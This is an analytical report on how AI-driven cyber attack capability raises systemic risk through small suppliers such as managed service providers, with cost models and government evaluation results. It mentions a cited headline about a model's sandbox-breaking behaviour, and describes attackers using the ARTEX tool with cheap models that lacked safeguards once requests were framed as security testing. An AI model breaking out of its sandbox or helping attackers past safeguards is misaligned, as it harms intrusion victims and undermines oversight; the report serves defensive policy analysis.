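# Weak suppliers and systemic cyber risk as AI attack capability spreads

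## What weak nodes are and how they connect to critical systems

Systemic cyber risk is the risk that a cyber incident disrupts a service that much of an economy or society depends on, such as hospital care, payments or electricity. The incident can start inside a hospital, bank or utility, or at a company that provides it with software, computing or a service such as blood testing. These suppliers are often smaller and easier to break into than the organisations they supply.

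A hospital might buy its IT support from a thirty-person firm that also serves two hundred other customers, including dental practices, a law office and a haulage business. The hospital and the dental practices probably do not know that they share a supplier. The firm's technicians rarely visit. They use remote management software, which controls many customers' computers from one console and lets them install programs, reset passwords and restart servers at any customer's site. Anyone who steals a technician's login or finds a serious flaw in the console may be able to do much the same.

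Arrangements like this imaginary hospital's are common. An attack on the British firm Advanced took down systems behind the 111 emergency line of the National Health Service (NHS). At the time, Advanced had 25,000 customers, and more than 140 NHS trusts used its software, according to The Stack's *Major MSP "Advanced" hacked* (2022).

### The parts of the chain

The outside firm is a managed service provider (MSP), a company that runs other organisations' IT systems, usually with administrator access to them. There is no universal definition, but *Managed Service Providers Market Study* (2025), which the British government commissioned from Frontier Economics, uses four conditions. The service must be provided to another organisation; rely on networks and information systems; consist of continuing management, administration or monitoring of IT; and involve a connection to the customer's network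 or access to its systems. The last condition matters most here because it separates an MSP from, say, an accountant, who may also serve two hundred firms but cannot switch off their servers. In its advisory *Protecting Against Cyber Threats to Managed Service Providers and their Customers*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) says that MSPs usually need both a trusted network connection and privileged access, and that their customers range from large operators of critical infrastructure to small businesses.

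An organisation with connections to many others, like this MSP, is a hub. A weak node is an organisation that is easier to break into than others that depend on it or connect to it. Weakness is therefore relative to another organisation. Size is only a rough guide to it, though some evidence supports using it. In DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the British government's annual survey, 43% of micro businesses (one to nine staff) required two-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password, compared with 90% of large businesses (250 staff or more). But a hospital full of ageing machines may well be easier to breach than the smaller firm that maintains them, which would make the hospital the weak node.

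A downstream customer is any organisation that uses a supplier's product or service, directly or through another firm. If the law office in the example stores documents for a bank, the bank is also downstream of the MSP, even if nobody at the bank has heard of the MSP. Few organisations review the risks from their suppliers. In a survey by DSIT and the Home Office, only 15% of businesses had done so for their immediate suppliers, and 6% for their wider supply chain. Even among large businesses, fewer than half had reviewed their immediate suppliers.

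Many suppliers host customers' data in a shared cloud service without ever accessing the customers' own machines. Each customer is a tenant, with a separate account and separate data. This separation keeps a dental practice from opening a hospital's files, but it gives less protection against an attacker who has taken over an administrator's account at the supplier, since that account may have access to many tenants' data.

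A patch is a software change that removes a known flaw, but it works only once someone installs it. *Choosing a managed service provider (MSP)*, a guide for small firms from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends installing patches for critical and high-risk flaws within 14 days. Among British businesses, 34% have a policy of applying security updates that fast. Actual patching looks slower. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, a yearly study of security incidents by the US telecoms company Verizon, found that organisations took a median of 43 days to deal fully with flaws that attackers were already known to be exploiting. They fully fixed only 26% of such flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before.

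If the MSP puts off a security upgrade, it keeps the savings, while much of the loss from a later break-in falls on the hospital and its patients. Economists call that loss an externality, a cost or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others. A contract that makes the MSP pay for its customers' losses reduces the externality, but a firm of thirty people could hardly cover the losses from a hospital closure.

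One firm's security work can also benefit others. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that when many institutions share the same code or supplier, a firm may gain less from finding and disclosing a flaw than the whole system does, so firms may do too little of it. A published warning about such a flaw is close to a public good, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. Security in general is not a public good in this sense, because the MSP can monitor only the networks of customers who pay for monitoring.

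### How one organisation's weakness harms another

The most familiar route is a trusted connection. An intruder breaks into the MSP, opens the remote management console and sends commands to the hospital's computers, which accept them because they come from the supplier. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), similarly defines a supply chain attack in *Supply chain attacks* as one in which someone compromises a product, service or technology that an organisation buys, then uses it to get into that organisation's systems.

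According to TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's analysts traced many third-party incidents to ordinary lapses, such as missing two-factor authentication, unchanged credentials and accounts with more permissions than they needed. The hospital can influence some of these. It can give the MSP only the permissions that the job requires and insist on a second login step, which is also what the NCSC tells small firms to do.

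An attack can also harm the hospital without reaching its network, by stopping a supplier from delivering what the hospital buys. London hospitals cancelled thousands of procedures after an attack on the blood-testing company Synnovis, according to ITPro's *NHS supplier DXS International confirms cyber attack*. A second laboratory with spare capacity or a rehearsed way of working without the usual system might have restored the test results, but better firewalls at the hospitals would not have.

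Both of these are contagion, in which a compromise or an outage passes from one organisation to another through a connection. Defending against one can expose an organisation to the other. A hospital that learns of an intruder at its MSP can cut the link to stop the break-in, but it then has no IT support and perhaps no working systems.

In a common-cause failure, many organisations fail together because they share a component, even if they have no connection to one another. The ICO's list of well-known supply chain attacks includes log4j, a free piece of logging software that developers had built into a great many products. An attacker who knew of the flaw in it could attack each affected organisation separately. Cutting links to suppliers does little good in such a case. How long each organisation stays exposed depends on how quickly it discovers that it has the component and installs the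 patch.

Real incidents combine these routes. A flaw in a widely used remote management tool would be a common cause, because it would expose many MSPs at once. Intruders could then move from each MSP to its customers through trusted connections, and some of those customers would stop delivering to their own customers. The routes are still worth distinguishing, because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. Tighter permissions protect against the intruder at the MSP, a spare supplier against the outage, and fast patching against the shared flaw.

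### Ease of breach and reach

The risk a node poses to a network of organisations depends on both how easily someone can breach it and how much that person can then reach or stop. The saying that security is only as strong as its weakest link is misleading for a whole network because it doesn't separate the two. It does fit an attack on a single organisation. An attacker who wants to get into a particular hospital needs only one workable route, so the easiest route sets the hospital's level of protection.

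Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be. Say a dental practice has a 10% chance of a breach in any year, and a breach there affects nobody else. The MSP is much better defended, with a 2% chance, but a breach there affects all 201 of its customers as well as the MSP itself. The expected number of organisations affected per year is the chance of a breach multiplied by the number it affects:

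- dental practice: 0.10 × 1 = 0.1
- MSP: 0.02 × 202 = about 4

Although the practice is five times easier to breach, the MSP accounts for forty times as much expected harm. Halving the MSP's chance of a breach would spare about two organisations a year on average, compared with 0.05 for the practice.

Reach can also change. Suppose the MSP divides its customers into ten groups of about twenty, each with its own administrator accounts, so that a break-in opens only one group. With the same 2% chance of a break-in, the expected number of customers reached falls from about four to about 0.4. This assumes that getting into one group doesn't make it easier to get into the next, which is optimistic if the same technicians hold all the logins.

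The sum counts the hospital as one organisation, the same as a dental practice, although closing the hospital does far more damage. It also averages over years, although the harm at the MSP falls in one year out of 50, when some two hundred organisations need emergency help in the same week. And it measures reach by the number of organisations exposed, which works for an MSP with administrator access but not for a blood-testing laboratory. A failure at the laboratory could halt a hospital's operating theatres even if the laboratory had no access to the hospital's network.

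Hubs such as MSPs can also improve security. DSIT and the Home Office found that only 3% of micro businesses had someone in an IT role looking after cyber security; usually the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager did it. A competent MSP will tend to do the job better, so each small firm that signs up may become harder to breach. But each one also adds to the number of organisations that a single break-in at the MSP could affect. Whether the network as a whole is safer depends on how good the MSP is and how well it separates its customers, and small firms will find both hard to judge.

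The British market gives some idea of who the hubs are. Frontier Economics identified 12,867 active MSPs in March 2025, mostly by searching company websites for descriptions of their services. Of the 10,843 it could assign a size to, 65% were micro businesses and 24% were small businesses, but 321 large providers took 86% of the revenue. That share may be too high, since accounts with revenue figures were available for only about one company in eight and small companies are often exempt from filing them. Revenue is also a poor measure of reach, because a hospital's support contract is small next to a multinational's turnover and may be held by a firm of nine people. The study estimated staff, revenue and services, none of which shows how many customers' systems a provider could access.

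### How common these connections are

The most quoted figure comes from Verizon, which found that a third party had some part in 48% of breaches. It is based on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, drawn from incidents between October 2024 and November 2025 with victims in 145 countries. The share had already doubled from 15% to 30% in the previous edition, as Security Management reported in *Verizon 2025 DBIR*, and the rise from 30% to 48% is the "60%" increase in this year's headlines. Verizon collects its cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurers. The cases are not a random sample, so some of the rise could reflect which ones the contributors happened to send.

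"Third-party involvement" is also broader than it sounds. According to TechTarget, Verizon counts three situations: a flaw in a vendor's software running on the victim's own systems, a break-in at a vendor that stores the victim's data, and a break-in at a vendor from which the intruder moves into the victim's network. Only the third matches the example of the hospital and its MSP. The 48% also includes breaches through flaws in products from the world's largest software companies, which are hardly weak nodes.

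In another respect, the 48% figure is too narrow. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have been disclosed to an unauthorized party. The figure therefore excludes supplier outages that disrupt customers' services without leaking data, and for a hospital these may be the larger danger.

Third parties were involved in 55% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses and 32% of those in healthcare. The lower figure for healthcare is weak evidence that hospitals depend less on suppliers. Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes differ between industries, and staff mistakes, most of which need no third party, make up an unusually large share of healthcare breaches. The 55% covers breaches in which small firms were the victims, so it does not show how often attackers used a small firm to get into a larger organisation.

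The best recent figures on businesses' use of outside cyber security providers are British. DSIT and the Home Office surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to represent businesses across the country. They found that 44% of micro businesses used an outside provider, up from 39% a year earlier, as did 64% of small businesses (10 to 49 staff) and 70% of medium-sized ones (50 to 249 staff). The share was lower among large businesses, at 42%, possibly because they have their own specialists.

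The question was about security providers, so a firm that pays someone to run its email and repair its laptops, with no mention of security, could reasonably have answered no. The share with outside IT support of any kind is therefore probably higher. The survey also left out sole traders and public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, so it covers neither the very smallest firms nor NHS hospitals. Still, using outside providers appears to be normal for firms with 10 to 249 staff.

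AI models that find and exploit software flaws could make these connections safer or more dangerous. Aldasoro and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on who gets the most advanced tools and what incentives they face. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026), the first organisations to get Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were 12 partners, mainly US technology companies and banks, and some 40 others. If attackers obtain comparable tools before small suppliers can use them for defence, these weak nodes will fall further behind the organisations that rely on them.

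## How cheaper attacks make small organisations worth attacking

A criminal who wants money has little reason to attack a supplier just because it is easy to break into. The attack also has to pay. Roughly speaking, it does when

p × (G + A) > C + F

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* is what the attacker can gain from the victim itself, *A* is the value of onward access to the victim's customers, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and *F* is the expected penalty (the chance of arrest multiplied by how much the punishment would cost the attacker). For a dental practice, *A* is close to zero. For an MSP with two hundred customers, it could be much larger than *G*.

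Most of this reasoning comes from Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, although the terms for onward access and punishment are additions. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, pointed out that attackers cannot tell in advance which targets will yield money, and that each wrong guess wastes effort. If 1% of targets would yield money, attacking everyone is profitable only when the net gain from a success is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Attackers do better by picking the most promising targets, but they then miss some that would have yielded money. In one of Herley's examples, 10% of targets are worth attacking and a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. Even with a good method of telling targets apart, the most profitable strategy leaves 18% of the worthwhile ones alone. That share grows as attempts become more expensive, so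 an organisation can neglect its security for years without coming to harm.

Sending a fraudulent email to a million people costs little more than sending it to a thousand, whereas breaking into a company's network used to take skilled work at each company. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that attackers who put in effort for each victim must choose victims worth more than the average. AI replaces much of the specialist's time with computing power. Each attempt still costs money, but if that cost is low enough, ordinary victims become worth attacking too.

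### Why many weak organisations escaped

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, August 2025) makes this argument about what it calls trailing-edge organisations, which have old software, few security staff and slow patching. Such organisations are common, yet most had avoided a seriously damaging attack. Murphy and Stone attribute this to a shortage of attackers. Someone had to choose the target, break in and navigate an unfamiliar network, and many people with those skills could earn a comfortable, legal living in software. As evidence they cite the ransomware group Conti, which advertised jobs that required considerable training. With more staff, it would presumably have attacked more victims.

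Fear of prosecution reduced the number of attacks further, so a firm that spent little on security could reasonably expect that nobody would get round to attacking it. Murphy and Stone call this a form of "security by obscurity".

They expect AI to weaken both limits. An attacker can hand much of an intrusion to a model and pursue many targets at once, and people with little training can attempt attacks that once needed a specialist. Models also help attackers turn the published description of a flaw into a working attack. One of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to exploit several serious published flaws within hours. Investigators may also lose clues to an attacker's identity, such as reused malware and regular working hours. In the formula, *C* falls, *p* rises for beginners, and *F* falls for everyone.

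The prediction about *F* is the most speculative of these. Murphy and Stone expect investigators to develop new methods eventually, and think attackers will benefit mainly in the short term.

A rival explanation for the lack of damaging attacks is that capable attackers hold back because they fear provoking a government. If so, cheaper tools might change little. Murphy and Stone reply that restraint becomes harder to coordinate as more people are able to attack, and that attackers cannot predict how much damage they will do. After the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel pipeline company, the alleged attackers said they had not meant to cause widespread shortages.

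The point about unpredictable damage seems stronger, since a criminal may fear a government regardless of what other criminals do. It also applies well to small suppliers, because someone who breaks into a thirty-person IT firm may not know that a hospital depends on it. Fear of governments is a poor explanation for why dental practices escaped attack, since a government is unlikely to retaliate over one.

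### What AI models can do on test networks

Murphy and Stone were writing before the largest jumps in the ability of the most advanced AI models to find and exploit software flaws and carry out multi-step intrusions. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability partly with 95 short tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a planted flaw. Aldasoro and colleagues cite AISI results in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time on the expert-level tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time. The gap between the two models probably means little, because AISI reported 73% for Mythos Preview in an earlier post.

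That post, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also covers a harder test. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10, as reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

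These tests were easier than many real attacks. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once inside, but that its success against well-defended ones was unproven. These caveats are less reassuring for very small firms because, unlike banks, few of them employ people to watch for intruders.

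Defenders make a large difference where they exist. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time on undefended test networks and 0–55% once the researchers added AI defenders. A smaller model running on the defender's own hardware did as well as a leading model in several scenarios, which suggests that useful defence doesn't always require the most expensive AI. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) found that models could complete some realistic attacks but often failed at long sequences of steps, gave different results between runs and were misled by decoy systems.

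Newer models have overcome some of these obstacles. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to completing The Last Ones, a less secure network, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so the stronger security stopped that model but not its successors.

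AISI had switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards for the test, so a criminal using the public versions would not get the same results. But safeguards offer much less protection with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. If the shorter lag holds, models as capable as the Astra models could be available for download during 2027. AISI cautions that open models may not reproduce the most recent jumps in capability.

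### What an attempt costs

AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of the text or code that a model reads or writes. Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At prices then, that would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on models such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models.

If an attacker has a 2% chance of gaining $50,000 from a small firm, the attempt is worth $1,000 on average (0.02 × $50,000), leaving aside any penalty. That is many times the cost of using the cheapest models, but less than the cost of using Mythos Preview. With the same 2% chance, an attack using Mythos Preview would be profitable only if the gain was more than $250,000 to $500,000.

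The comparison assumes that both models succeed equally often, which they almost certainly don't. It is more useful to ask how often each would have to succeed for the attacker to break even on a gain of $50,000:

| Model | Cost of one attempt | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $5,000–$10,000 | 10–20% |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 | about $1,000–$2,000 | 2–4% |
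| Cheapest models, such as DeepSeek | $50–$100 | 0.1–0.2% |

To break even, one of the cheapest models needs only a hundredth of the success rate that Mythos Preview needs. Whether it can reach even that rate depends on the network. On The Last Ones, AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released seven months earlier. A model that cannot complete a necessary step will fail however many times it is run. But an attacker with a cheap model can skip difficult networks until they find one that takes only a few steps to break into. That network is more likely to belong to a small firm with a handful of machines and an old, unpatched server than to a bank. Cheap models may therefore increase the danger to weak nodes in particular, even if they never get through a well-run network.

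A supplier can be worth more to an attacker because it also provides access to its customers. If the small firm is an MSP, and access to its customers is worth another $450,000, the same 2% chance is worth $10,000. That would cover even the highest cost estimate for Mythos Preview.

The cost estimates are uncertain and may well be too high. AISI put a 100-million-token run on its test networks at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. One possible reason for the gap is that providers charge much less for text that a model reads repeatedly, as it does throughout a long attack. All these figures leave out the cost of failed preparation, stolen logins bought from other criminals, and the attacker's own time.

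Prices are also falling. AISI compared costs on short tasks that both models solved every time, and found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. DeepSeek's model came out five months later and performed about as well on such tasks. If an attempt at the level of Mythos Preview became twenty times cheaper, it would cost $250 to $500, less than the $1,000 expected return from the 2% chance of $50,000. But short tasks are a poor stand-in for whole intrusions, so any estimate of how soon that might happen is a guess.

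As computing gets cheaper, the expected penalty matters more. An expected penalty of $1,000 would still deter an attacker who spends $100 on an attempt worth $1,000. That gives the police some influence over attacks on small firms, provided they can identify the attackers.

### How the capability reached ordinary attackers

A capable model is of limited use to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask it. ARTEX, a free tool for automated security testing, removes much of that difficulty. The user describes a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one from an outside provider.

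According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026), a developer known as "Autumn-27" released ARTEX on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in July 2026. Its stated purpose was authorised testing, in which organisations have their own systems probed for weaknesses, but attackers were using it by August. Some of their intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

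*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it. The tool remained available in modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition. In early November, researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the public internet. The number of installations is probably much higher, because many consoles sit behind firewalls. Some of the exposed consoles may belong to legitimate testers or curious people rather than criminals.

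ARTEX works with leading American models, but the FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on consoles controlled by attackers. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. They were capable enough, relatively cheap, and showed no noticeable safeguards when the user presented the work as security testing. Attackers' choices therefore fit the bottom row of the table better than the top one. Restricting access to the most advanced models delays the spread of their abilities but has little effect on attackers satisfied with a cheaper model.

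Some attackers avoid paying for the AI models they use. Greig reported that Amazon's security team found groups using ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models and then using those keys to run further thefts, which leaves the keys' owners to pay for the computing.

The FBI considers ARTEX especially good at finding neglected systems, including supplier portals and old services. It also generates a lot of suspicious traffic, which is a drawback against a company with staff watching for alerts. Even then, the speed of the attack leaves them little time to respond. The traffic hardly matters if the target has nobody monitoring its systems.

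The National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and named ARTEX as the main tool (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency stressed that the weaknesses were already known and that the tools gave attackers no new capability. This supports the idea that AI is making attacks cheaper more than it is changing their nature. Lower costs alone may be enough to expose firms that had relied on being too much trouble to attack.

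### Are small organisations being attacked more often?

If Murphy and Stone are right, organisations that attackers once overlooked should now be suffering more attacks. The large yearly datasets cannot yet show whether this is happening. Verizon's 2026 report and the British government's latest survey cover nothing after December 2025, which was before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and well before ARTEX was released. Aldasoro and colleagues use Verizon's totals to show that reported breaches jumped in 2025, but the increase could have come from organisations of any size.

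The evidence from 2026 is incomplete and mixed. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, without a comparable rise in attacks. By early November, when Martin (2026) covered the National Cyber Security Centre's annual report in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, experts had still not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws. Three weeks later, the agency described a "marked rise" in attacks assisted by AI. Some of these may have replaced attacks that people would otherwise have carried out by hand, in which case the total would have risen by less.

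The known victims of ARTEX also don't look particularly small. The FBI's examples include South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people, and its list of affected industries ranges from defence to telecommunications. But large victims are more likely to appear on such lists, because a break-in at a bank makes the news, while a dental practice may never discover one or may tell nobody except its IT supplier.

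Size is an imperfect test of the argument because large organisations can also be trailing-edge. Murphy and Stone's main example is Equifax, the US credit-reporting company that lost records on about 148 million Americans in 2017 after leaving a known flaw unpatched on one old system. A better test would compare attacks on well-run and badly run organisations of similar size, before and after the new tools appeared.

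*Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, distinguishes the number of attacks from the harm they do. Large companies attract ransomware groups because they can pay more, but they can also afford better security. Surnow suggests that the heaviest losses may fall on smaller and foreign firms, some of which could go bankrupt. This forecast could hold even if large companies remain the most frequent targets.

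There is strong evidence that attacks have become cheaper and easier to launch, but so far only weak evidence that attackers have shifted towards small organisations, partly because so little time has passed.

### Turning access into money

Attackers might also be leaving small firms alone because making money from a break-in is harder than breaking in. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argued that a stolen bank password is worth little by itself, since banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. A thief needs "money mules", people who accept the transfer and send the money on in a form that the bank cannot recover. Each mule can be used only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits the number of thefts. Access to hijacked computers also sold for little, with criminals able to buy a thousand for about $100 to $180.

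Those figures are old and mostly concern individuals. Ransomware has since made it easier to profit from companies, because the victim pays the attacker directly. Surnow lists ransoms of $4.4 million from Colonial Pipeline in 2021, $15 million from the casino operator Caesars in 2023 and $19 million from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges in 2026, but these are all large organisations. Ransomware can also earn attackers very little compared with the damage it does. Murphy and Stone note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses but brought in only about $250,000.

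The time it takes to negotiate ransoms and launder the proceeds could limit ransom attacks on small firms. Suppose a criminal group has time to handle ten victims a month. If 2% of its attempts succeed, it needs 500 attempts to find ten victims, which costs $25,000 to $50,000 at $50 to $100 per attempt. If the cost falls to $1 per attempt, $50,000 buys 50,000 attempts and about 1,000 break-ins. The group still has time for only ten victims, so it will choose the most profitable. Hundreds of small firms would have been broken into, but most would receive no ransom demand.

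On that view, cheap attacks could leave many small firms breached but unharmed, at least until the attackers sell the access to someone else. The protection would weaken if many new groups entered the business or if AI also took over the work that follows a break-in. There are early signs of both. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with little expertise run complex attacks, and Amazon found a campaign that used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges, which exist partly to stop money laundering. Thieves who steal access to AI models avoid the problem because they can use what they steal without first turning it into cash.

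The difficulty of collecting money probably limits attacks on dental practices, but it does little to protect an MSP. A group choosing ten victims out of a thousand would have good reason to include an MSP with access to two hundred others. Some attackers don't need to collect money. According to Greig, Microsoft said that Chinese state-backed attackers had used ARTEX against ConnectWise, an IT management software company. Such groups may value access to a supplier's customers for espionage.

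## Why defensive AI reaches small organisations last

The weaknesses that attackers have been exploiting with ARTEX were already known, so many victims could probably have protected themselves without AI by installing a patch or shutting down an old service. Defensive AI is AI used to find and fix flaws, detect intrusions or respond to them. So far it has helped most with finding unknown flaws. People still have to install the fixes, and small firms have few staff to spare.

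### From a flaw to an installed patch

Suppose the thirty-person IT firm's remote management software has a flaw. Someone has to find it, and someone has to confirm that it is real and serious. The software's maker then writes and distributes a patch, and the IT firm installs it. Finally, someone should check that the installation worked and that no intruder got in beforehand.

Some of the best figures on the early stages come from Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic reported in its *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May that Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 apparent flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 and found 1,587 to be real and 1,094 to be as serious as the model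 had estimated. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

The drop from 6,202 to 75 makes patching look slower than it was. Finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and many of those periods had just begun. Anthropic may also have missed unannounced patches. But the company accepted that part of the shortfall was real. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes.

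Companies that scanned their own code patched flaws faster because they didn't have to wait for an outside volunteer to read a report and write the fix. Users of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks.

AI can help at the later stages too. Many early users of Mythos Preview have it write patches, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and similar models can watch for signs of an intrusion. But to install a patch at a customer's site, such as a hospital, a technician has to know that the customer runs the affected software, find an hour when it can do without the server, and undo the change if the appointment system stops working. A model could draft the plan, but somebody with authority over the server has to carry it out or trust the model to do so.

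A firm without security staff may not get that far, because nobody reads the warning or knows which programs the firm runs. It can also easily skip the final check, since everything appears to be working.

### Who got the strongest tools, and when

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public, so that they could fix important software before attackers had anything comparable. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for participants and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

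In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. If only a few hundred organisations can have a model, choosing those whose fixes protect the most people makes sense, but it rules out almost every small firm, including an MSP with two hundred customers. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

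OpenAI began with looser rules. Its *Trusted Access for Cyber* introduced a programme for verified defenders, with $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But OpenAI gave its least restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that such programmes let AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

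Anthropic lowered its own barriers to access considerably in October with a new three-level scheme. Glasswing members moved to the highest level. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, any organisation or individual with a paid plan can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as responding to incidents and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, is available on these terms. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost once the free credits ran out.

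The thirty-person IT firm could therefore apply today if it confirms that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces the keys that connect its programs to the model at least every seven days. From 15 December, it will need a login method that resists phishing and can no longer use long-lived keys.

Approval covers only the firm's own systems. To do security work for its customers, the firm needs separate permission for each service, and its staff must run the model and review whatever the customers receive. These rules are sensible, because without them an intruder who took over the firm's account would gain a powerful model and a route into two hundred organisations. But firms that already have decent security can meet the rules most easily.

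Many small firms don't need special access. Anthropic's general models block most cyber work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic, 2026), but they still review code, patch known problems and help sort security alerts. The blocking has also eased. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. For a dental practice, the main obstacle now is probably having nobody to use the tools.

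Access outside the United States is less reliable. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cyber security agency, received Mythos Preview, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). But most countries had no organisation in the group Anthropic announced in June. The US government later used export controls to suspend access to the next version, Mythos 5, and Anthropic then restored it for some US organisations with the government's approval. A foreign utility that relied on such a model could lose access because of a US government decision.

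### More patches to install

The increase in discovery is visible in public data. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They also found that newly published critical flaws, those scoring at least 9 out of 10 for severity, rose from an average of about 7 a day in 2018–21 to 10 a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026.

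Aldasoro and colleagues caution that the counts reflect the growth of the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws, as well as AI. The latest figure covers only seven weeks, and fixes may continue at this rate or slow as the old flaws run out. The link to AI is more direct for Firefox. Anthropic says that Mozilla, which develops Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

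Finding more flaws makes software safer in the long run, but it can leave slow patchers worse off for a while. Most of these flaws existed before anyone reported them. Once a patch and a public description are out, attackers can work out where the flaw is and look for organisations that haven't installed the patch. The average number of such flaws at a firm is roughly

new patches per day × average days to install them

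Suppose the IT firm's software gets two critical patches a month, and the firm takes Verizon's median of 43 days to install each one. At any moment, it has about 2.9 published flaws left to fix (2 × 43 ÷ 30). If the number of patches doubles, it has about 5.7, and it would have to install patches in half the time to return to 2.9. The same doubling would hardly matter to a cloud company that installs every patch within a day, because its number of unfixed flaws would rise only from 0.07 to 0.13.

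The calculation is based on the firm patching at its usual pace. But a technician who was already behind will probably take longer per patch when twice as many arrive, so the backlog could more than double.

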